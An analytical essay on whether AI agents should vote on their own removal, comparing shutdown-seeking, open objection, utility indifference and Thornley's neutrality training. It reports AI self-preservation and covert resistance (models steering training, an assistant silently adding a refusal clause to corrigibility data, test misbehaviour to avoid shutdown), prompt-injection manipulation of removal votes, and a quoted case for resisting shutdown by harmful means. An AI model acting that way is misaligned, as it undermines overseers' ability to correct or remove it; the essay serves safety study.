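A shutdown-seeking agent would vote for its own removal every time, but it would be a poor fit for a town like Mira's. The design relies on shutdown being hard to reach, and a removal vote makes it easy. On the first day, the agent could propose its own deletion and ask six neighbours to agree. The neighbours would learn nothing from its "yes" about whether it was faulty, because it would vote the same way if it were sound. Several such agents might make matters worse, because they could vote one another out. Conitzer notes that, under some theories of rational choice, an AI of this kind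 would help similar AIs shut down, because its help is evidence that they will help it too.

### Misbehaving to get shut down

The main objection to shutdown-seeking is the danger that Soares and colleagues warned about, that an agent might do harm to get its shutdown button pressed. They prove that this incentive arises whenever the agent values shutdown highly enough. Suppose an agent scores 10 for ordinary work and has a 10% chance of being shut down. Starting a fire would reduce the value of its work to 8 but raise the chance of shutdown to 70%. If it scores shutdown at c, behaving well is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c and starting the fire is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7c. Starting the fire is better once c exceeds 11, so the agent only has to value shutdown slightly more than its work.

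A town that deletes arsonists gives any agent that wants deletion a reason to commit arson. Mira's record of arson followed by a "yes" vote is what one would expect from such an agent, though nothing published suggests that Mira set the fires to get itself deleted, and its prompt told it to stay alive.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows how hard it is to design the agent's surroundings correctly, but is not a decisive objection to the goal. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images in order to be switched off, its developers can switch it off and adjust the next version. They could also respond with a "slow shutdown", cutting the AI's computing power until it can barely function, so that misbehaving becomes a worse way to reach its goal than working. If people found deployed AIs with this goal too troublesome to use, developers could restrict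 the goal to the testing stage and give the deployed versions other goals, though those versions would then lack the tripwire.

Conitzer's answer is to give the AI an easier way to get shut down than causing harm. Developers could set up a website that triggers shutdown as soon as anyone visits it, since an AI able to manipulate people into shutting it down could presumably get one of them to visit the site.

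These replies are reasonable for a developer who controls the agent's environment and can tolerate a few failures. They work much less well when peers control the removal. Neighbours of an arsonist agent want it gone quickly and would be unlikely to agree to a slow shutdown that kept it in town. The first failure could also be serious. For this reason, Soares and colleagues prefer an agent that is indifferent to shutdown, though Goldstein and Robinson think the exact balance of goals this requires would be much harder to train.

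Training could also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that is meant to seek shutdown but comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. The agent might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

### Exploiting an agent's readiness to go

An agent willing to be removed is easy for a rival to remove. Shutdown-seeking agents are an extreme case, since a competitor would only have to give one access to its shutdown button. Conitzer worries about a related problem, in which people come to depend on an AI that one day finds a way to shut itself down. An agent that defers to evidence is also at risk, because a rival can supply false evidence. 星島日報 reported that residents in the follow-up simulation "killed" another agent over unchecked claims, which would have been even easier if that agent had agreed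 with them.

Present-day models can be persuaded to endorse their own removal. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes agents that share a lake and can vote to exile one another. When the lake could not support everyone and exile meant death, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note telling them to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. Neither note changed how much the lake could support. Anyone able to insert a sentence about duty into an agent's prompt could probably get it to vote for its own removal.

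The best reply to the manipulation objection is that the argument from evidence supports deferring to the group only while the group's error rate is low. If rivals can get a false accusation passed whenever they like, the group will vote for removal whether or not the accusation is true, so deferring to it has no value. An agent would be much harder to exploit if it asked for the evidence, checked it against its own logs and told its principal before voting. Some manipulation would still succeed, which is another reason to prefer a pause to removal.

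It is difficult to train an agent to do this without also teaching it to make excuses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a guide for scoring a model's responses to a user who is considering shutting down an AI system. A good response judges the decision on its merits, gives no weight to the AI's own continuity and offers to help with the transition. A bad one tries to avoid shutdown by raising practical-sounding objections, such as transition risk or the loss of institutional memory. The distinction is sensible, but such objections are sometimes true, and a grader may not be able to tell when they are. A purchasing agent that had learned to avoid all such objections might not mention the network fault, and the suppliers' agents would then vote without knowing the one fact in the purchasing agent's favour.

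## The case for opposing removal openly

If a clinic's purchasing agent faces removal over a network fault and keeps quiet about the fault, it lets the clinic down, because the clinic loses its agent over a problem the agent did not cause. An agent works for its principal, so if the principal has not approved its removal, the agent should vote no, explain why, and tell the principal what is happening. If a valid final decision still goes against it, it should obey.

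### What the principal stands to lose

Deleting a purchasing agent could destroy half-finished negotiations, notes on which suppliers deliver late, and the log of everything the agent did, all of which belong to the principal. An agent that wiped them on its own initiative would exceed its authority, even if it believed the principal was better off without them. An agent that votes for its own deletion is trying to do the same thing with other agents' help.

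The log matters most, because the principal would need it to find out whether the accusation is true, so the argument holds even for a faulty agent. If such an agent votes for its own deletion, it helps destroy the evidence of its fault, and the principal may start a replacement with the same fault.

This conflicts with the argument that an agent should vote yes when its peers' votes suggest it is faulty. That argument shows, at most, that deletion would probably be good for the principal, which doesn't entitle the agent to act on it. The principal hasn't approved a "no" vote either, but it can still shut the agent down the day after one, whereas a deleted agent may be impossible to restore. If the agent is doing damage, waiting allows more of it, which is a reason for the agent to accept a pause in the meantime.

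The duty does not cover anything the principal has already agreed to give up. A buyer that accepts a marketplace's terms on expulsion has agreed to it, though few buyers would read those terms as permission to delete their records. The duty is also weak in Mira's case because Mira had no clear principal.

### A purchasing agent that reports a price-fixing offer

Suppose a bakery chain's agent buys flour on an exchange with seven member agents. Four of the others buy for rival bakeries, one works for a haulier and one for an insurer. The exchange deletes an agent and its records if 70% of members agree, which takes five votes. The rivals' agents propose that all the bakeries secretly agree on a maximum price to offer the mills. The agent refuses and reports the proposal to its bakery chain. The rivals' agents then move to delete it for "disrupting trade". They vote yes and the haulier's and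 insurer's agents vote no, so the agent's own vote will decide.

Suppose the agent initially sees a 30% chance that it is faulty. Suppose also that keeping it running is worth +10 to the bakery if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty. If the agent treats the other six as independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a four-to-two vote for removal raises the chance that it is faulty to 70%. Keeping it running would then be worth −11, so it should vote for removal.

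But the rivals would vote to delete the agent whether or not it was faulty, so their votes are not evidence of a fault. Only the other two votes are informative, and they lower the chance of a fault to about 7%. Keeping the agent running is now worth about +7.8. The tally is the same in both calculations, so the agent gets the right answer only if it knows why its peers are voting as they are.

An agent that objects by default doesn't need to know this. It would do the following:

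1. Vote no.
2. Send the bakery the motion, the tally and the rivals' messages through its usual channel, and ask for instructions.
3. Tell the other members that it disputes the charge and that the bakery has not approved its deletion. Whether to mention the price-fixing offer is up to the bakery, whose lawyers may not want to alert the rivals.
4. Propose a pause until the bakery replies.
5. Stop if the bakery tells it to, or if the motion passes and the decision is valid and final.

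The accusation might turn out to be partly true, for example if the agent had also been flooding the exchange with bids it never meant to honour. The bakery could then withdraw the agent from the exchange and still have the evidence against the rivals.

The argument from duty to the principal depends on the principal's conduct, so it is weaker if the bakery itself organised the price-fixing and the agent was following orders. The other members would then have a good reason to expel the agent, and appealing to its principal would only alert the culprit. Even then, open objection does limited harm, because the agent obeys the result of the vote.

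### Removal votes as a means of attack

If votes can delete agents, anyone who can sway enough votes can get the honest ones deleted. The table below gives the number of hostile agents needed to delete every honest agent in a group, one at a time, if each deletion requires 70% of all agents to agree and honest agents never vote to delete one another.

| Honest agents | Hostile agents needed if each target votes no | Hostile agents needed if each target votes yes |
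|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 |

In a town of ten with six hostile agents, the four honest ones are safe as long as they vote against their own removal. If each honest agent instead votes for its own removal when accused, the hostile agents can delete all four. After the second deletion they no longer need the target's vote, because they make up six of the remaining eight agents, which is more than the 70% needed.

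An attacker that starts with no hostile agents could register new ones or slip instructions into the messages that existing agents read. If several agents run on the same model, one well-crafted message might win over all of them. The attacker also chooses its targets, and it would benefit most from deleting the agents that report it. Agents that later read the records could conclude that reporting leads to deletion.

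Voting no by default also protects hostile agents. Four colluding agents in a town of ten can block every motion against them, and the town then needs those agents' principals or the platform's operator to step in. A better rule would let a small minority pause an agent but would not let any majority of peers delete one. Under a rule like Emergence World's, which only allows deletion, voting no is the safer default because the town can vote again on an agent it wrongly kept.

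### Whether an agent has interests of its own

The arguments from duty and security would apply even to an agent with no inner life. Some philosophers think future AI systems could also have interests, and that it would be wrong to design them to give up those interests too readily.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, consider AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being. They expect people to be tempted to make such AI into "cheerfully suicidal" servants, because the servants would be useful and their cheerfulness would make it seem that nobody was being wronged. Their clearest example comes from a Douglas Adams novel, in which a talking cow invites diners to eat it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that the cow fails to see that its life is worth more than a meal, and blame its designers for this. They conclude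 that designers should give any AI with this moral status a proper appreciation of its own value.

Schwitzgebel and Garza don't think self-sacrifice is always a failure of self-respect, since people sometimes die for things that are plausibly worth a life. They therefore find Sun Probe the hardest case. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It knows that its makers designed it to want this, approves, and dies in ecstasy as it transmits its last findings. The science is valuable, and Sun Probe isn't ranking its life below something trivial. They even suspect there is something beautiful about its sacrifice.

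They conjecture that the problem lies in Sun Probe's history, and compare it with that of Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other values and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. By the time of its own dive, Second Probe may be identical to Sun Probe in everything but its memories. They argue that Second Probe's choice is still freer and more its own, and that an AI that can reflect on its values as humans do should therefore get the time and experience to explore and perhaps change them.

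In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen finds much less wrong with built-in desires. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order, including people who love doing laundry. Humans didn't choose their hardwired desires either. He argues that if evolution produced humans who craved art or science, an exact duplicate made by the machine would surely be just as free as they were, and he sees no reason to treat a craving for laundry differently. The launderer pursues its own ends while serving other people's, so they are not using it merely as a means. If it reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, making it continue would be wrong.

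Petersen's duplicate seriously challenges the Sun Probe argument, because Sun Probe is nearly a duplicate of Second Probe. If the machine-made person is as free as the evolved one, it is hard to explain why Sun Probe's history matters so much.

The two sides disagree less about self-destruction than they seem to, though. Petersen says it would be wrong to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and he admits that even the servants he defends sometimes seem "ethically fishy" to him. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that servitude and early death can be kept apart, since a robot butler that takes nothing for itself will leave the last place in the bomb shelter to its owner. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) makes a different objection to willing servants, that designing AI with moral status to serve violates its autonomy.

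Nobody has shown that present-day agents have interests of this kind. If they did, their votes would be poor evidence of those interests. In the lake simulation, adding a note about duty or self-interest was enough to change how often agents accepted their own exile. A "yes" that depends on one note in a prompt looks much more like Sun Probe's enthusiasm than Second Probe's choice. A "no" can also depend on the prompt. Mira's prompt included an instruction to stay alive, so a vote against its deletion might have reflected only that instruction.

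It is also hard to limit the argument from self-respect to open objection. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that AI persons should be inclined to resist attempts to shut them down, "including by harmful means if the situation warrants". He thinks developers who want a safe and obedient AI should build one they know lacks humanlike moral standing. Someone who defends a "no" vote for the agent's own sake therefore has to explain why the agent should give in when it loses. Duty to the principal is a better basis for open objection, because it also explains why the agent should stop objecting once the principal has decided.

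### What Anthropic has promised its retired models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has taken some precautions in case its models have interests. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then drew up a standard process and published a support page.

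The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model described itself as "at peace with my own retirement" but wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic gave it a blog and kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for every model. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a reference page for developers, listed six more retirements that year. On that page, the company restates its commitment on weights and says it hopes to make past models public again.

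These promises would not have helped Mira, because they protect the model, not the character running on it. *Model weight preservation*, a blog post on the 2025 commitments, calls them a good precedent but expresses doubt that keeping weights does much directly, even for the models. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a promise to archive its memory, which would also protect the principal's records.

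*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, presents evidence that older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to be calmer about it, since the company says it trains models to view retirement more positively. Either way, a model's calm acceptance of removal may reflect its training more than its interests.

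### Would permission to object teach self-preservation?

An agent that practises arguing against its removal may learn to value staying on. *0. CAST*, the opening post of a series proposing that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal, describes corrigibility as nearly unique among goals in being both useful and "non-self-protective". Training that rewards an agent for persuading others not to delete it could undermine that property. This is the most serious argument against open objection, because the model might later resist when its principal tries to remove it.

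Much depends on what the training rewards. If developers reward every "no", they will probably get an agent that wants to survive. They should vary the circumstances, so that survival and duty call for different behaviour:

- The principal approves the removal. The agent should drop its objection at once.
- The vote is about another agent doing the same job for the same principal. The agent should object just as strongly as it would for itself.
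- The agent finds evidence in its own logs that the accusation is true. It should send that evidence to the principal.

An agent that objects only when it is the target has learned self-preservation, and developers can test for this before deployment.

Forbidding an agent to object at all would give control of it to whoever controls the vote, and might not remove its motive to resist. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and misbehaved when the scenario gave it no other option. This is only modest evidence that a legitimate way to object makes covert resistance less likely, because the tests don't show what the model would do after it had argued its case and lost.

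### Where open objection becomes covert resistance

The difference is mostly whether the principal and the group can see what the agent is doing. In practice it looks like this:

| | Open objection | Covert resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Gives its real reasons and discloses evidence against itself | Invents or exaggerates the costs of deletion |
| Other members | Asks them publicly to vote no | Misreports the tally or makes secret deals |
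| Records | Sends them to the principal's own storage | Copies itself to a server the principal doesn't know about |
| Handover | Finishes in the time allowed | Drags it out to postpone removal |

Records are the hardest case because an agent's memory is the principal's data and also makes up most of the agent's character, so a backup saves both. The agent should therefore tell the principal about any backup, store it where the principal can delete it, and never use it to start a second copy of itself.

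It's doubtful that training can reliably keep agents from opposing changes covertly. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make another model strongly corrigible, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause he hadn't asked for, allowing a model to refuse to carry out "a change it finds abhorrent". The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. When Lundqvist pressed Claude, it confirmed that it had added the clause and that its notes recorded no reason. The clause describes a kind of open objection, but Claude added it without telling him. This is one anecdote, and the addition may have been a careless mistake. Still, Lundqvist could have rejected the clause if Claude had raised the idea with him first.

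Some models also appear to reason about how their behaviour will affect their training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects signs of scheming with apparently good intentions. In one example, GLM-5.3 describes resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Developers would welcome that conclusion, but a model that chooses its behaviour for its effect on training could use the same method to protect a trait developers want to remove. According to N8 Programs, Claude Fable 5.2 has already tried to steer its training to preserve its values.

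Relying less on the agent's restraint would be safer. An exchange could automatically send every removal motion to the target's principal and delay deletion until the principal had replied. The bakery would then hear about the vote even if its agent said nothing, and the agent would have much less reason to vote.

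## The case for staying neutral

An agent that votes on its own removal is judging its own case, whichever way it votes. Courts and parliaments have long had a rule against this, and the maxim for it, *nemo iudex in sua causa* ("no one should be judge in his own case"), goes back to Roman law. Stepping aside for this reason is called recusal. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that members of the US Congress by custom do not vote on their own expulsion. This is about the closest parallel in human institutions to Mira's position.

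Thomas Hobbes, whom Vermeule quotes, gave two reasons for the rule. People presumably act for their own benefit, so "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". And even if one party were perfectly fair, letting it judge would mean letting the other party judge too. The first reason applies somewhat differently to AI agents, because an agent's vote may reflect its prompt more than its interests, as in the lake simulation. Such a vote is weak evidence of whether the agent is faulty, so the group loses little by leaving it out.

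Vermeule himself calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". One of his objections is that people with a stake in a decision are often the best informed about it. An agent can mostly address this by giving evidence without voting. Cases where everyone has a stake are harder. US federal judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay under a "rule of necessity", which allows them to hear a case when a conflict of interest would otherwise disqualify every judge.

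In a removal vote, the accused agent may easily not be the only one judging its own case. On the flour exchange, the four rival bakeries' agents wanted to delete the agent that had reported their price-fixing offer, so they had a stake in the result too. If everyone with a stake stepped aside, only the haulier's and insurer's agents would vote, and both opposed the deletion. If only the accused agent stepped aside, the four other biased votes would remain. Recusal is much more attractive as a rule for the whole group than as something only the accused agent does.

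A rule against voting also does not change the agent's motives. An agent with a strong reason to stay could obey the rule and still lobby the voters. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have nothing to gain from influencing their removal.

### Making removal worth as much as staying

The earliest of these designs is utility indifference. In the paper of that name, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose keeper sits with a finger on a detonator. If the AI wanted to turn against people, it would first have to take control of the explosives or the keeper. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it wouldn't bother, since a plan without that step has fewer ways to fail. The designers would only need to be able to adjust how the AI scores outcomes, not to understand what it wanted.

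Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. In the earlier notation, the agent expects V if it stays and W if others remove it, which happens with probability p. The designers add a compensating term f to the agent's score whenever it is removed:

f = V − W

The agent's expected score is then

(1 − p)V + p(W + f) = (1 − p)V + pV = V

For each action it considers, the agent calculates a bonus equal to what it would have achieved by staying minus what it expects to get from being removed. With this bonus included, its expected payoff no longer depends on the probability of removal, so it gains nothing by changing that probability.

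Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent expects 10 if it stays and 2 if its peers remove it. The compensating term is 8, so both outcomes are worth 10. The agent could then do any of the following:

| Action | V | W | f | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Spend 1 on lobbying against removal | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Spend 0.1 on disproving a false accusation | 9.9 | 1.9 | 8 | 9.9 |
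| Accept a discount worth 0.1 for voting yes | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8 | 10.1 |

The agent gains nothing by lobbying against its removal, even if lobbying would cut the chance of removal from 90% to zero. The design is meant to have this effect, and it works in both directions. The agent won't use resources to bring about its removal either, so it has no reason, for example, to start fires in the hope that its neighbours will delete it.

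The last two rows show a drawback of neutrality. A supplier can win the agent's vote with a discount worth 0.1, because any addition to one side breaks a tie. The discount would work even if it lapsed on the agent's removal, because W would stay at 2, f would rise to 8.1, and the adjusted score would still be 10.1. Soares and colleagues prove that before the button is pressed, an indifferent agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. The purchasing agent would therefore vote for its own deletion today in return for a discount on next month's orders.

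For the same reason, the agent wouldn't give up even 0.1 to tell the other members that a network fault had caused the duplicate orders. If it could tell them without giving anything up, it would still have no reason to prefer that to keeping quiet. It might report the fault to the clinic so that someone could fix the network, which would help with future orders. But it wouldn't do so to save itself, even if the clinic badly wanted to keep it.

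### Preparing for removal, and managing the news

An agent that acts as though it will never be removed makes no preparations for removal. Suppose writing notes for a successor would mean a loss of 0.1, and removing the agent without them would mean a loss of 50 for the clinic. The agent wouldn't write them, because the compensating term makes up for the whole loss of 50.

This is worse when an agent has created other programs. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for a construction site's heavy machinery, but would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone shuts the agent down. Carey and Everitt likewise find that agents indifferent to shutdown may build subagents that don't obey shutdown instructions. If a town deleted such an agent, the programs it had created might keep running.

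Indifference can also give an agent a strange reason to bring about its own removal. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so V would be 10, and the compensating term would make shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because its adjusted score is then 10 either way, even though heads is no more likely than before. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it.

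In a town with removal votes, an agent could do the same thing by arranging in advance for its neighbours to delete it if its project failed. Its "yes" vote would then be a result of the scoring rule, even though it would look like an admission of failure.

Small changes to the compensation matter a lot. Carey examines a simpler version that gives the agent whatever it would expect to receive once it had reached the point where the button is pressed. That agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point, or to take the button apart and use the parts for something else.

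*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that balancing the two outcomes is nearly impossible and proposes abandoning the attempt. Its agent would prefer that nobody pressed the button but would have one duty not to interfere and another to comply. This is much closer to human recusal, since a judge who steps aside may still care a great deal about the result. A bribe of 0.1 would not sway such an agent if the duty covered its ballot. But somebody would have to decide what counts as interfering, including whether sharing evidence about a network fault does.

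### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different approach, which is to train agents not to rank staying against going at all. He calls a possible "life" of an agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

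1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

Someone can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. In Thornley's example, a person might be torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and remain torn when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and mint equally, they would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio. No single numerical score can represent this pattern, so Thornley calls such preferences incomplete.

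A small discount need not settle a choice between options that an agent does not rank. Suppose the purchasing agent must choose between leaving today for certain and staying for exactly a month. Under utility indifference, a discount of 0.1 for leaving is enough to make it leave. Under POST, the discount makes leaving today better than leaving today without it, but no better than staying a month, so the agent still picks at random, and would do so even if the discount were 1,000.

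It would be alarming if an agent picked at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley argues that competent agents won't face that choice, because they are never certain how long they will last, so every option leaves some chance of each length. He shows that, for such choices, POST and some further conditions lead to a rule he calls Neutrality. If one option is better than another for at least one possible length, and no worse for any other, the agent picks it, regardless of how the options change the odds of each length. The agent therefore never accepts a worse outcome just to shift those odds.

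His illustration is an agent that wants only to make paperclips:

| | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because however long the agent ends up running, it makes one more paperclip by not resisting. For the same reason, it would not lobby before a removal vote.

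In a removal vote, the agent chooses between uncertain lengths of operation, because it might survive after voting yes or be deleted after voting no. Suppose a supplier offers a discount of 0.1 for a "yes" and pays it however the vote turns out. Voting yes is then better at every length, so Neutrality requires the agent to take the offer. Thornley's design therefore protects against bribes when the agent chooses between fixed lengths, but in most real votes its ballot could be bought for as little as an indifferent agent's.

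Neutrality does better at getting an agent to prepare for removal. Thornley also derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might still write a will. Likewise, a neutral purchasing agent that cared about the clinic would write notes for its successor if the notes were useful enough in the cases where it was removed early.

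In a discussion of the later experiments, one of the researchers concedes that POST does not guarantee that an agent won't create subagents that resist shutdown. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was creating, so people would probably notice.

Another concern is that traders could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of swaps until it has paid for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but the design only requires that it be possible.

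### What neutrality costs the principal

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they are jailed, they would rather have kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, about paying someone $10 to protect a parked car, and replies that his agent is different. The car owner prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, but the agent does not prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it is not making a mistake by its own standards.

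This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help a principal who wants the agent to stay. In Thorstad's example, an agent collecting coins is shut down after two steps, or after five if it presses a button. Ordinary agents learn to press the button and collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and suspects it may be higher than the danger of shutdown resistance justifies.

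A clinic could bear the full loss from an agent's neutrality in a removal vote. Suppose a message with a downside of 0.1 would have prevented a wrongful deletion that left the clinic worse off by 10. Staying neutral would then have been the worse choice. How bad a choice neutrality is depends on how often groups delete sound agents, and on how much harm agents would do if they fought for their survival.

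### Training agents to be neutral

Unlike most proposals for shutdown, Thornley's has some experimental support. The training method, called DReST, puts an agent through the same task many times and pays it less for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it can vary them only by choosing at random. For collecting a coin of value c, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

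Here, i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer life twice. Its third reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the longer life again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Dividing by m keeps longer lives from earning more reward merely because they contain more coins.

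Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents moving around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary how long they ran. Depending on the training algorithm, they were also 11% or 18% better than ordinarily trained agents at collecting the coins available in the time they had chosen. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids. However, the comparison favours neutral agents because it does not penalise them for choosing a short run with few coins.

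A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the team's newest results, from two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained both on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts of a new kind, where a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each possible length. Doing so always raised the expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would accept the trade and a neutral agent would not.

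| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run (50% is neutral) | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models learned the training task almost perfectly, and much of the effect carried over to a kind of choice they had not trained on. The bottom row makes the effect look more complete than it is. If Qwen picked its answers according to its probabilities, as deployed models often do, it would still pay to influence its shutdown in about three cases out of ten. In an earlier test of influence over a human overseer, training had a weaker effect on a smaller Llama model, cutting the rate from 91% to 47%.

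The researchers also ran control tests to check that the models weren't just avoiding anything to do with shutdown. Qwen mostly passed: it favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so left its score unchanged. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule.

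These are encouraging results for a first attempt, but they come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. In the main test, influencing shutdown always meant postponing it, so the results provide little evidence about whether training would stop an agent from seeking its own removal, as Mira did. None of the models voted. Qwen was nearly indifferent when influencing shutdown required no sacrifice, which suggests that a neutral agent might vote at random if voting required none.

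### Why abstaining may not be neutral

An agent that wants to stay out of the decision would presumably abstain, but whether abstaining keeps it out depends on how the group counts votes. The table below shows how many of the other agents must vote for removal under a 70% rule, assuming they all vote.

| Agents in the group | Target votes yes | Target votes no | Target abstains, all agents count | Target abstains, only votes cast count |
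|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 10 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

If the threshold is based on all agents, abstaining always has the same effect as voting no. If it is based only on votes cast, abstaining has the same effect as voting yes in a group of eight or nine, and as voting no in a group of seven or ten. The effect is never in between, because the threshold has to be a whole number of votes.

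The difference can be large. Suppose each of the other seven agents in a group of eight independently votes for removal with probability 70%. The motion passes 65% of the time if it needs five of their votes, but only 33% if it needs six. An agent that abstained without checking the rule could accidentally halve or double its chance of removal. Voting at random would put the chance at about 49%, so it is arguably more neutral than abstaining.

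On the seven-member flour exchange, the bakery chain's agent would have avoided removal under either rule by abstaining. Removal would then have had only four votes, one fewer than needed when all members count. Those four would have been 67% of the six votes cast, which is also too low when only votes cast count.

A group comes closest to letting the target recuse itself by leaving it out of the count and requiring 70% of the other members. In a group of eight, that means five of seven. If the rules count all eight members, the target can reproduce this result only by voting for its own removal. In a group of ten, it would have to abstain or vote no. An agent therefore can't reliably recuse itself through its own vote, and a group that wants neutral targets should change how it counts votes.

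### Whether a neutral agent may give evidence

Recusal normally applies to judging, and a person who may not judge a case can still be a witness in it. This distinction has not always been drawn the same way. Vermeule notes that in an older Roman code, the maxim against judging one's own case seems to have come from a rule against testifying on one's own behalf.

A group voting on whether to remove an AI agent should not ban that agent's evidence, because the agent often holds the only full record of what it did. Evidence can also make removal less likely without being manipulative. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent correctable, which helps to convince the programmers that the agent itself is correctable. Thornley similarly counts it as resistance if an agent avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying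 the user.

A neutral agent could hand over its complete logs, including anything that counted against it, and answer the other members' questions. It would not choose which parts to show, argue for a verdict or offer anything in return for votes. Complete logs are important because an agent that picks its own evidence can influence the vote even if it never argues in its own defence.

The designs described above give the agent no reason to disclose evidence honestly when doing so takes effort. Developers would have to make the agent value honest disclosure for its own sake, enough to outweigh the effort, whether or not the evidence affects the vote. This would change what the agent cares about while it is running, but neither utility indifference nor POST rules that out.

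### Neutral toward peers, obedient to the principal

Thorstad's distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences helps reconcile neutrality about removal with an agent's duty to its principal, who usually cares whether it stays. An agent may have no general preference between staying and going, but still prefer to go when its principal has asked it to. Even if everything else turns out the same, a history in which the agent follows the request differs from one in which it ignores it, and an agent that respects its principal's wishes has a reason to prefer the first.

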